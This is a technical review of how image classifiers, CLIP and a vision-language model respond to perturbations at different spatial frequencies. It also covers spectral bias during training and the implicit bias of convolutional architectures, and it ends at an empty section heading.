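Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of successful PGD perturbations. Against a standard model, the perturbations were spread evenly over the frequency grid, like random pixel noise, so they are high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. Against an adversarially trained model, they were skewed toward low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. These results contradict many researchers' assumption that adversarial perturbations consist mostly of high frequencies, on which several proposed defenses, including JPEG compression, are based.

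Tsuzuku and Sato studied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the signs of the input gradient. They found almost all of the power of FGSM perturbations at the frequencies where their heat maps showed high fool ratios. These frequencies varied with the dataset and architecture and were not always high. They also examined the frequency content of universal perturbations that other researchers had computed for six ImageNet networks. These perturbations also appeared to exploit the networks' sensitivity to low and middle frequencies.

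In the most direct comparison, Krishnamachari and colleagues plotted the spectra of PGD perturbations next to the gradient profiles of the attacked models and found a close match. They then trained a model with a penalty that suppressed the gradient's power at low and high frequencies. PGD perturbations against this model had most of their power at middle frequencies. The frequencies in a gradient-based perturbation thus follow the target model's gradient profile, as expected of an attack that builds its steps from the input gradient.

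Attacks at other frequencies are still possible despite the match. Yin and colleagues expected that an attacker could easily find errors in their standard model by searching only low frequencies, so removing high frequencies should not make a model robust.

One result seems to contradict the finding that perturbations against adversarially trained models are mostly low-frequency. Chen and colleagues compared the spectra of attacked and original images and reported that they differed mainly at middle and high frequencies, for both standard and adversarially trained models. But they plotted the ratio of the two spectra, and photographs contain very little at high frequencies. Suppose a low-frequency wave in the image has amplitude 100 and a high-frequency wave has amplitude 1, and the perturbation adds 5 to the first and 1 to the second. The perturbation has 25 times as much power at the low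 frequency, yet the low-frequency wave grows by only 5% while the high-frequency wave doubles. The ratio can therefore be largest at high frequencies even when the perturbation is mostly low-frequency.

### CLIP

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, can classify a picture without task-specific training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured CLIP's frequency profile on ImageNet pictures and found that the gradient of the loss with respect to the strength of each wave extended well into the middle and high frequencies.

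They then ran PGD with the perturbation confined to one frequency band and measured how much it changed CLIP's internal representation of the image. Low-band perturbations, such as 0 to 30 cycles, changed it only slightly when the ℓ∞ limit was below 4/255, while middle- and high-band perturbations changed it a lot. To match the effect of a high-frequency attack with a limit of 2/255, a low-frequency attack needed a limit of about 16/255, which left visible wavy patterns in the image.

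Nie and colleagues also split the gradient's energy (its squared length) into a low-frequency band and everything above it. In three versions of CLIP's image encoder that take 224-pixel images, 89% to 90% of the energy was above the low band. In a fourth, which takes 336-pixel images, 95% was. The researchers interpret these shares as a spectral vulnerability common to large pretrained image encoders.

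These shares are less striking once the number of waves in each band is taken into account. The table of energies does not give the edge of the low band. If it was 30 cycles, as in the band attacks, the low band contains only about 5.6% of the waves in a 224-pixel image and 2.5% of those in a 336-pixel one. A gradient with equal energy in every wave would then have 94% and 97% of its energy outside the band, more than CLIP's gradient has. On that assumption, the average low-frequency wave in CLIP's gradient has roughly twice the energy of the average wave overall. CLIP would be more sensitive to a single low-frequency wave than to a typical high-frequency one, but still easier to attack with the whole upper range.

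These energy shares explain only part of the gap between the attacks. Under an ℓ2 limit, the advantage depends on the square root of the energy, so a 90% share against a 10% share gives a factor of about three, whereas the two ℓ∞ limits differed by a factor of eight. Nie and colleagues derive a conflict between the attack's direction and a constraint to low frequencies, but their derivation assumes that the strongest attack directions are high-frequency, so it can't also explain why they are.

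CLIP can fail without any fine-grained noise. In the same work, an attack that only remapped the colors of the whole image cut CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%, and its effect survived low-pass filtering. This attack isn't comparable with the PGD results because it doesn't restrict each pixel to a small change. But it does show that the preference for middle and high frequencies holds for small additive perturbations, not for every way of fooling the model.

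### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture together with text and answer in words. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacked one of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 400 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called SEED-Bench. They ran PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 in three versions:

| Frequencies allowed | Attack success | Answers changed |
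|---|---|---|
| Low only | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High only | 82.25% | 94.75% |
| All | 81.25% | 95.25% |

The low and high versions differ in success by 13 questions out of 400, which is within what chance would produce. The results support Wani and colleagues' conclusion that the model is vulnerable across the spectrum, but they do not show that it is equally sensitive to every band. About 95% of answers changed in all three versions, so the attack is close to its maximum success rate. A smaller limit might reveal differences between the bands, as it did with CLIP, where low-frequency attacks were weak under small limits and caught up only under large ones. The two results are therefore compatible, although they come from different models and tasks.

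In a second test, Wani and colleagues added random noise instead of a chosen perturbation, and about half of the model's answers changed regardless of whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or unfiltered. This rate is surprisingly high, because the tests included noise levels as low as 1/255, and shifting, rescaling or rotating the picture changed only 6% to 12% of the same model's answers. If something other than the noise's frequency content caused most of the changes, the similar rates are weak evidence about which frequencies the model is most sensitive to.

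### How far the "low and middle" claim holds

The claim that standard classifiers are most sensitive to low and middle frequencies holds for many convolutional networks trained on ImageNet when they are tested with single waves and the very lowest frequencies are excluded. The sensitivity of these networks peaks at middle frequencies, and the lowest-frequency waves have comparatively little effect. The claim fits standard SVHN models even better.

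Standard CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models are most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, both by the gradient measure and on single-wave maps. Filtering shows that they also depend on fine detail. The claim that image classifiers in general are most sensitive to low frequencies is therefore false.

For transformers and CLIP, the answer depends on how sensitivity is measured. Small attacks on CLIP are far more effective at middle and high frequencies than at low ones, but the low band may still have more gradient energy per wave. Anyone applying the claim to a new model needs to state the dataset, image size and perturbation size, and whether "most sensitive" refers to one wave or a whole band.

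## Do networks learn low frequencies first, and does that set their sensitivity?

Networks trained by gradient descent usually fit the slowly varying parts of a target function (its low frequencies) before the rapidly varying ones. This order is a poor predictor of which image frequencies a trained classifier is most sensitive to. Standard CIFAR-10 models end up most sensitive to middle and high image frequencies, although at least one was most sensitive to low image frequencies early in training.

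### Fitting a sum of sine waves

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) used a task simple enough to measure function frequency directly. The input was a single number between 0 and 1, and the target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50. They trained a six-layer network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, on 200 evenly spaced points. Every 100 steps, they computed the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared each component with the target.

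The network fitted the components in order of frequency, lowest first. The order stayed the same in a second version, where the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so that the highest initially contributed about a hundred times as much squared error as the lowest. Random changes to the trained network's parameters damaged the high-frequency components much more than the low-frequency ones, which suggests that high frequencies need more finely tuned parameters.

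Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found the same order in a different network, which had one hidden layer and a smooth, S-shaped activation function called tanh. It learned the three parts of sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x from lowest frequency to highest. "Frequency principle" is another name for spectral bias, and the term already appears in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018).

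Xu and colleagues needed indirect tests for images. In the first, they projected MNIST and CIFAR-10 images onto the direction in which the dataset varies most and computed a one-dimensional Fourier transform of the network's outputs along that direction. In the second, they averaged the outputs over nearby images to get a low-frequency part and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. The low-frequency part converged faster in both tests. The second test included VGG16, a full-sized convolutional network.

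### Why each component has its own learning speed

When a very wide network trains, its parameters move so little that training is almost a linear process. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, use this approximation to predict learning times. Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the training examples and y the list of targets. A matrix H, called a kernel, describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. A step with learning rate η changes the error as follows:

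u(t+1) − y = (I − ηH)(u(t) − y),

where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of H is a pattern of errors that H only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Along each eigenvector, the error therefore shrinks independently:

error after t steps = (1 − ηλ)^t × initial error.

A component with ηλ = 0.1 loses half its error in about 7 steps, while one with ηλ = 0.001 needs about 693.

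If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. Their eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k², where k is the function frequency, so the learning time should grow as k². Basri and colleagues measured exponents between 1.94 and 2.15 in four settings, one of them a residual network with ten hidden layers. In a separate demonstration, a network learning the sum of two sine waves (k = 4 and k = 14) fitted the slower wave after 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, but needed about 22,000 epochs to fit both. That is a ratio of about 440, while the k² rule alone predicts about 12, so the demonstration is better evidence that low frequencies are learned first than that learning time grows as k².

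The theory assumes a squared-error loss, evenly spread inputs and parameters that barely change during training. Basri and colleagues leave open how well it describes large practical systems. Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs on a flower-shaped curve in a plane and found that high frequencies along the curve became easier to learn as they added petals. A function that varies slowly across the plane can still change quickly along a winding curve, so results for a line or circle may not carry over to photographs.

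The eigenvalues also depend on the activation function. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) compares ReLU with the Hat function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and is zero elsewhere. The paper analyzes a one-layer model in which only the output weights learn. With ReLU, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as the fourth power of the number of units. With a suitably scaled Hat function, the ratio stays bounded and all components should converge at similar speeds.

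Hong and colleagues then trained full networks on the sum of three sine waves. The tanh and ReLU networks showed spectral bias, but the Hat network did not. The activation function may not account for the whole difference, because the Hat network's random initial parameters had a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the others.

### From function frequency to image frequency

Suppose a classifier's score oscillates in the same way as the label disturbance that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tied to a single wave:

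score = A sin(2πf⟨X, F_k⟩).

As before, k is the image frequency and f is the function frequency. The input gradient of this score is

2πfA cos(2πf⟨X, F_k⟩) · F_k.

The gradient points along F_k for any f, so a bias toward low f tends to keep the gradient small but doesn't favor any particular k. Xu and colleagues state that their principle concerns what they call response frequency, not image frequency. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) describes confusion between the two as widespread.

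Photographs contain much less of the fast waves than of the slow ones, so the inner product ⟨X, F_k⟩ between an image X and a wave F_k varies over a smaller range when the frequency k is high. Suppose it varies between −10 and 10 across a dataset for a slow wave, and between −0.1 and 0.1 for a fast one. To rise from −1 to 1 over that range, the classifier's score needs a slope of 0.1 along the slow wave but 10 along the fast one. A network that learns gradual functions first would then tend to use the slow wave first.

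The tendency to learn low frequencies first depends on the data. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) used synthetic images whose classes contained different frequency bands. Networks learned one class first even when its images contained only the highest band, because those frequencies distinguished it best.

### Function frequency in real classifiers

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured spectral bias in full-sized classifiers by disturbing the training labels. They moved part of each label's weight from the correct class to all classes equally, by an amount that oscillated with the image's ℓ2 norm. A network that has learned the disturbance predicts the disturbed labels of new images better than their clean labels. On CIFAR-10, networks learned low-frequency disturbances almost immediately and higher-frequency ones later, but did not learn the highest-frequency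 ones within 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a disturbance of a given frequency more easily.

In a second method, the researchers recorded a network's outputs along straight lines between test images and computed the share of the variation above a fixed function frequency. For CIFAR-10, they used 2,000 pairs of images from the same class and 9,000 pairs from different classes. As training went on, the function varied more rapidly between classes but more smoothly within each class, and this difference was larger in more accurate models. The difference also grew on ImageNet, although in some models the function became less smooth within classes too.

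When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tied the label disturbance to a single wave, CIFAR-10 networks learned it most readily for waves of low but nonzero image frequency. The researchers offer three possible causes and do not choose between them:

- Training examples cover the low-frequency directions more densely.
- High-frequency waves are weaker in photographs.
- Convolution itself may favor low frequencies.

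The second cause also affects the test directly. With f fixed, a disturbance tied to a weak wave hardly changes from one image to the next, so the network has less to learn. The experiment measures how readily a network learns labels that depend on a wave, not how strongly a normally trained network responds to adding that wave, so it does not conflict with the high-frequency sensitivity of standard CIFAR-10 models.

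### A two-frequency example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a linear model predicts a label y from the strengths of two uncorrelated image waves, one slow and one fast. Each strength z averages zero. The wave's power λ is the average of z², and its covariance with the label, c, is the average of z times y.

| Wave | Power λ | Covariance c | Final weight c/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
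| Fast | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |

If the label has variance 1, each wave has a correlation of 0.5 with it. The two waves are equally informative, but the fast one has a tenth of the other's amplitude.

Let the loss be half the average squared error. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, each weight w changes at the rate

dw/dt = c − λw.

Starting from zero, the solution is

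w(t) = (c/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

| Training time t | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10.5 | 100 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of slow wave | 0.048 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight of fast wave | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 3.16 | 5.00 |

At first, both weights grow in proportion to c, so the slow wave's weight is about ten times as large. It reaches half its final value at t = 0.7, and the fast wave's weight does so at t = 69. But the fast wave's weight overtakes the slow wave's at about t = 10.5 and ends ten times as large.

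These weights are the slopes of the model's output along the two waves, so they are its frequency profile. The model learns the low image frequency first but ends up more sensitive to the high one. The model is linear at every stage, so a rise in function frequency cannot explain the change.

The final model is ten times as sensitive to the fast wave but relies on both waves equally, because weight times amplitude is 0.5 for each. More generally, when the label has variance 1, each wave's final weight is its correlation with the label divided by its amplitude. So the fast wave would end with the smaller weight only if its correlation were less than a tenth of the slow wave's.

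Convolution can change which frequencies a network learns. In *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) found that linear convolutional networks use only the dominant frequencies of the patterns that separate the classes, so they may never learn the weaker ones.

### The order of image frequencies during training

A real network can follow the same course as the example. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, computed the input gradient's spectrum after each epoch while a ResNet-50 learned CIFAR-10. The peak moved from low image frequencies through middle ones to high ones within about 20 epochs, then stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. The number of waves in each ring is the same in every epoch, so it can't explain this movement. Test accuracy rose fastest during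 the first 15 epochs, when low and middle frequencies dominated the gradient.

The evidence from ImageNet is mixed. *EfficientTrain* (2022) reports that removing high frequencies from the test images did not lower accuracy early in training, which suggests the network relied on low frequencies first. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) compared accuracy on blurred images at epochs 10 and 195 for a ResNet-50, and at epochs 5 and 140 for a vision transformer. Neither network depended more on low frequencies at the earlier epoch. The shift may already have happened by that epoch, because an ImageNet epoch contains about 25 times as many images as a CIFAR-10 epoch. Both ImageNet tests also measure reliance, which may not change at the same rate as sensitivity. In the two-frequency example, the weights are equal at t = 10.5, but the slow wave still contributes ten times as much to the output.

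### Simplicity bias in CLIP

More recent work often uses the broader term "simplicity bias" for a network's tendency to learn simple functions. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured it in CLIP models. They took two images from different classes and gradually changed only one frequency band of the first toward the same band of the second. They added up the changes in the model's score during this process and divided the sum by the ℓ2 distance between the two bands. Their measure of simplicity bias is this value for the low band (the bottom 25% of the frequency range) divided by the value for the high band (the top 20%).

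| CLIP image encoder, after further training on CIFAR-10 | Low band | High band | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 |

By this measure, the transformer leans most toward low frequencies, but the ranking of the two ResNets depends on training. Before the further training, averages over five datasets give a ratio of about 0.47 for ResNet-50 and 0.54 for ResNet-101, the reverse of their order in the table. Resizing may affect the CIFAR-10 values, as in the earlier comparison of transformers. If the researchers split the bands after enlarging the images to 224 pixels, the high band contained little except artifacts of the enlargement.

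The measure uses image frequency as a stand-in for function simplicity, so the ratios alone can't show that one causes the other. In a more informative experiment, Chang and colleagues made the function smoother by replacing ReLU in the ResNets with a version that bends gradually at zero. At the smoothest setting, ResNet-50's high-band sensitivity fell from 2.06 to 1.33, while its low-band sensitivity barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22. ResNet-101 also became much less sensitive to the high band, although the drop wasn't steady across settings. A preference for smooth functions can therefore shift a model's sensitivity toward low image frequencies, at least in these networks.

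### What early stopping and regularization would change

Spectral bias helps explain why low image frequencies can dominate early in training, but it explains much less of the final sensitivity profile. In the linear example, that profile depends on how strong each wave is in the data and how well it predicts the label. For CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues found that the final peak was at the opposite end of the spectrum from the initial one.

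Early stopping should preserve more of the initial order. In the example, stopping at t = 10.5 would leave the two weights equal, but the model would explain only 30% of the label's variance, compared with 50% after full training. For early stopping to have this effect on the network that Lin and colleagues trained, training would have to end within roughly the first tenth of the schedule. On ImageNet, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) reports that a ResNet-200 relied more on high frequencies when its developers stopped training early.

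Regularization with a penalty on large weights has a similar effect in the example. Adding (μ/2)w² to the loss for each weight changes the final value to

w = c/(λ + μ).

With μ = 0.1, both weights are 0.45 and the model explains 29% of the variance. With a larger penalty, the slow wave has the larger weight. This happens because the model needs a large weight to use a weak wave. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) extends this idea to deep networks. Its theory predicts that stronger regularization and greater depth both make a network's sensitivity follow the frequency content of its training images more closely, and its experiments on depth mostly support this prediction.

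A penalty would have its clearest effect on waves that are almost absent from the data. If both λ and c are zero, gradient flow leaves the weight at its random starting value however long training lasts, while a penalty shrinks it toward zero. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, argue that real datasets leave part of the profile similarly unconstrained. They found that removing some frequencies from the training images barely affected accuracy. Models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp had similar accuracy on seven datasets, but the Adam and RMSProp models were more sensitive to changes at those frequencies.

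Reducing high-frequency sensitivity does not necessarily make a model harder to attack. When Chang and colleagues used a smoother activation function in CLIP's ResNet-50, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 96.0% to 96.7%, but accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 fell from 41.2% to 26.6%.

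## What does a convolutional architecture contribute?

In a linear convolutional network, the input directions that produce the largest and smallest responses are single waves, but convolution doesn't determine which waves. In several experiments, small kernels also shifted trained networks toward higher frequencies, though only on datasets with useful fine detail. The usual theoretical explanation for this shift is incomplete.

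### How a convolution acts on a wave

A convolutional layer slides a short list of numbers, the kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the kernel by those numbers and adds up the results. The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbors:

output at pixel n = (xₙ₋₁ + 2xₙ + xₙ₊₁)/4.

Suppose the row wraps around, so that its last pixel is the left neighbor of its first, and the input is the wave cos(ωn), where ω = 2πk/N for k cycles. The two neighbors add up to 2 cos ω · cos(ωn), so

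output = [(1 + cos ω)/2] · cos(ωn).

The same wave comes out, multiplied by a number called the gain. The kernel (−1, 2, −1)/4 has the gain (1 − cos ω)/2. On a row of eight pixels, the gains are:

| Cycles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1)/4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| (−1, 2, −1)/4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |

The first kernel blurs and the second picks out fine detail. Both have the same width, so convolution itself favors neither low nor high frequencies. An asymmetric kernel also shifts the wave sideways without changing its frequency.

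The Fourier transform preserves squared length, so the squared length of the convolution's output is the sum of gain² × strength² over all waves. A mixture of waves therefore can't grow by a larger factor than the wave with the largest gain, or by a smaller factor than the wave with the smallest gain. A linear map's singular vectors are the directions it stretches most, least and in between. For a convolution, these directions are waves, whereas for a general linear layer they can be any set of perpendicular directions.

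### From one layer to a network

Tsuzuku and Sato prove that much of this carries over to larger linear networks with wrap-around padding:

- With several channels, each frequency has its own small matrix, which turns the wave's strengths in the input channels into strengths in the output channels. The most amplified input is still a single wave, with its own strength and position in each color channel.
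- In a stack of layers, these matrices multiply frequency by frequency, so waves remain the singular vectors.
- A skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, adds the identity matrix at every frequency.
- After training, a normalization layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which can be absorbed into the convolution before it.
- A layer with stride s keeps only every s-th position along each axis. It mixes waves whose cycle counts are equal modulo N/s, so its singular vectors can be combinations of those waves.

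For example, stride 2 keeps 16 pixels from a row of 32, and cosine waves of 3 and 13 cycles have identical values at those 16 pixels. In two dimensions, stride 2 mixes waves in groups of four. Many ImageNet networks halve the resolution five times, from 224 pixels to 7, which increases the group size to 1,024 waves. For such a network as a whole, the result is much weaker than "the most sensitive direction is a single wave".

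The propositions cover average pooling, which is a convolution with a stride, but not max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that max-pooling made their LeNet and DenseNet models less sensitive to single waves. VGG networks also use max-pooling, but on CIFAR-10 the most effective wave changed 72.2% of VGG's predictions, compared with 63.3% of LeNet's.

### Why small kernels treat neighboring frequencies alike

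A kernel of width 3 contains three numbers, and these fix its gain at every frequency. The square of the gain always has the form

A + B cos ω + C cos 2ω,

which can't have a narrow peak. On a 224-pixel row, the gain of (1, 2, 1)/4 changes by at most 0.014 from one whole number of cycles to the next. A kernel as wide as the image, by contrast, can have an independent gain at each frequency.

Tsuzuku and Sato checked this by training single 3 × 3 layers on 32 × 32 inputs to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave. The layers also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. This helps explain why sensitive frequencies form connected regions on a heat map instead of isolated points.

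Depth can strengthen a frequency bias that the individual layers share, because their gains multiply. On a 32-pixel row, one layer with the filter (1, 2, 1)/4 halves a wave's power at about 5.8 cycles per row, while a stack of ten halves it at about 1.9. Stacking layers with the filter (−1, 2, −1)/4 concentrates the response at high frequencies in the same way.

### Which linear classifier training selects

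We have so far taken the kernel as given, but in a trained network it depends on the data and on the training algorithm's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied this bias for networks without activation functions. Every such network computes a score ⟨β, x⟩ for some list of weights β. Both designs they compared can produce any β, but gradient descent finds a different β in each.

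They consider two classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, with labels y = ±1 and an exponential loss. This loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the result describes the direction in which β grows. For a fully connected network of any depth, it is the direction that solves

minimize ‖β‖₂ subject to y⟨β, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training image.

For one full-width convolution followed by a fully connected layer, the quantity to minimize is instead ‖β̂‖₁, the sum of the absolute wave strengths of β, because the two layers' strengths multiply at each frequency. Two factors with a product of size b have the smallest sum of squares, 2b, when each has size √b. Keeping the squared weights small therefore keeps the sum of b over all frequencies small. With L layers, the minimum at each frequency becomes L·b^(2/L), which favors using few waves even more strongly.

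Suppose there is a single training image with label +1, in which two waves have strengths 1 and 0.8:

| Network | Weights on the two waves | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Change needed in the first wave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.61 and 0.49 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| Full-width convolution | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The convolutional network drops the weaker wave, which makes it easier to fool with a single wave. But it is harder to fool if the attacker may change each wave by up to the same amount. That amount must reach 1 for the convolutional network but only 0.91 for the fully connected one. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) uses the same theorem to argue that architecture affects robustness even among linear models.

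Gunasekar and colleagues assume that training reaches zero loss and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. For more than two layers, they prove only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) recovers these results with fewer assumptions, for gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

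Other work studies diagonal networks, in which each layer multiplies each coordinate by its own weight, just as a full-width convolution multiplies each wave by its own weight. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) finds that the bias toward using few coordinates grows with depth and weakens when the initial weights are large. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the theory to training with finite steps in networks deeper than two layers, where the bias also depends on the step size and the whole path of training.

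None of these results shows a bias toward high frequencies over low ones. In the example, the stronger wave dominates regardless of its frequency, and in photographs the stronger waves are usually the low-frequency ones.

### Small kernels weaken the preference for few waves

Practical networks use kernels of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels, and for these the bias is different. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculate the smallest sum of squared weights with which a two-layer network can produce a given β. For single-channel inputs with D pixels and a kernel with K weights, they prove that

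2√(D/K) · ‖β‖₂ ≤ cost ≤ 2√D · ‖β‖₂.

At K = 3, the two limits differ by a factor of only 1.7, so the cost is roughly proportional to the ordinary length of β, as in a fully connected network. A strong preference for few waves appears only when the kernel is nearly as wide as the image. The number of output channels makes no difference.

For kernels of width 2, Jagadeesan and colleagues give a formula. The squared cost is proportional to the smallest value, over all α between −1 and 1, of

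Σ |β̂ₖ|² / (1 + α cos(2πk/D)).

When α is near 1, the penalty is small for low frequencies and large for high ones, and when α is near −1, the reverse holds. Neighboring frequencies always have similar penalties. The formula is symmetric between the two ends of the spectrum, so which end has the smaller penalty depends on the data.

Yun and colleagues show how this happens with a single training image. The kernel becomes (1, 1), which blurs, if neighboring pixels are positively correlated, and (1, −1), which responds to differences, if they are negatively correlated. The correlation in question is

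Σ xₙxₙ₊₁ = Σ |x̂ₖ|² cos(2πk/N),

which is positive when low frequencies dominate, as they do in photographs. With two classes, a weighted difference between the classes' images takes the place of the single image. Fine detail can dominate that difference even if it is weak in every photograph.

*Towards Understanding the Generalization Bias of Two Layer Convolutional Linear Classifiers* (2018) reports a similar effect in experiments where each input had one nonzero pixel. When the label depended on whether the pixel's position was odd or even, the learned kernel's weights alternated in sign. In three other tasks, the weights were mostly all positive or all negative.

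### The argument for a high-frequency bias

Josue Ortega Caro and colleagues nevertheless argue that small kernels push networks toward high frequencies. They first argued this in a preprint, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), and extended the argument in a journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024). Their theory rests on the uncertainty principle for Fourier transforms, which states that a signal can't be confined to both a few pixels and a few frequencies. If the kernel shrinks, some of its energy must spread beyond any narrow band of low frequencies. According to their theorem, smaller kernels in every layer shift the whole network's weights β toward high frequencies.

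The uncertainty principle supports only part of this conclusion. It implies that a small kernel responds to a broad range of frequencies, but not that it favors high ones. For example, the kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 is small but favors low frequencies.

To go from one layer to many, the preprint's proof also uses a false inequality, that the low-frequency share of a stack can't exceed the product of its layers' shares. On a row of eight pixels, 81.9% of the squared length of the filter (1, 2, 1)/4 is at frequencies of zero or one cycle per row. The inequality would limit two such layers to 67.1%, but their actual share is 94.2%.

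The theorem shows that a single small kernel can't respond to the lowest frequencies while excluding all higher ones. It doesn't establish a general bias toward high frequencies. Whether trained networks shift toward higher frequencies is an experimental question.

### Tests of kernel width and weight sharing

The experiments compared fully connected, full-width convolutional, small-kernel convolutional, and locally connected layers. A locally connected layer uses small kernels but learns a separate one for each position, so it lacks the weight sharing that defines convolution. The researchers measured the spectra of PGD perturbations and of the input–output weights. For networks with activation functions, they used the gradient instead of the weights.

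The results for linear models on CIFAR-10 agree with the theories of Gunasekar and colleagues and of Jagadeesan and colleagues. With one hidden layer, ‖β̂‖₁ averaged 1,598 for full-width convolution, 2,232 for the fully connected network and 2,623 for small kernels, while the ℓ2 norms were similar. Full-width convolution therefore produced the sparsest spectrum, and small kernels did not produce a sparse one.

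The researchers tested kernel width directly by training networks on gray-scale CIFAR-10 with kernels from 3 × 3 to the full image size of 32 × 32. The share of the weights' energy at high frequencies fell as the kernels grew, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

Caro and colleagues also compared the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it was higher for small-kernel convolution than for full-width convolution, both in the weights and in the perturbations. This frequency also varied with the dataset, so architecture and data both contributed. Locally connected networks had clearly different values from convolutional networks with kernels of the same size. In the preprint's CIFAR-10 spectra, the locally connected networks had less high-frequency energy, especially when deep. The effect therefore requires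 weight sharing as well as small kernels.

The pattern did not hold for MNIST or FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. On MNIST, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the architectures' perturbation spectra, and they attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency information. If small kernels forced networks toward high frequencies regardless of the data, the shift should have appeared on MNIST too.

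### Planted signals

In a further test, the researchers added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training and test image, with a different pattern for each class. A network that detected the pattern could classify perfectly. They placed it in a ring of low, middle or high frequencies and trained linear models, with these test accuracies:

| Linear model | Hidden layers | No pattern | Low | Middle | High |
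|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 41% | 99.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 41% | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolution | 1 | 39.8% | 100% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Full-width convolution | 3 | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 1 | 40.7% | 100% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Locally connected | 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small-kernel convolution | 1 | 41.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
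| Small-kernel convolution | 3 | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

Deep networks with small, shared kernels were far better at finding the faint middle- and high-frequency patterns. All the networks compared compute linear functions, so the differences come from training rather than activation functions.

The result may reflect learning speed as much as final preference. The high-frequency pattern had a thousandth of the low-frequency pattern's strength, and gradient descent learns weak waves slowly. The learning rates also differed between architectures. The advantage may arise because a small kernel's gain rises at many neighboring frequencies together, so the weak signals across a ring reinforce one another. A full-width kernel has to raise the gain at each frequency separately.

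Another version of the test placed the pattern at randomly chosen frequencies. When the share of waves carrying the pattern fell from 20% to 10%, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 79.6% for linear full-width convolution but fell from 53.3% to 45.3% for the fully connected model. This is consistent with full-width convolution having a bias toward using few waves. Small-kernel convolution was the most accurate in both cases, at 97.3% and 92.3%, but its weights were the least sparse, so sparsity can't be the main reason for its advantage.

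### Networks without convolution

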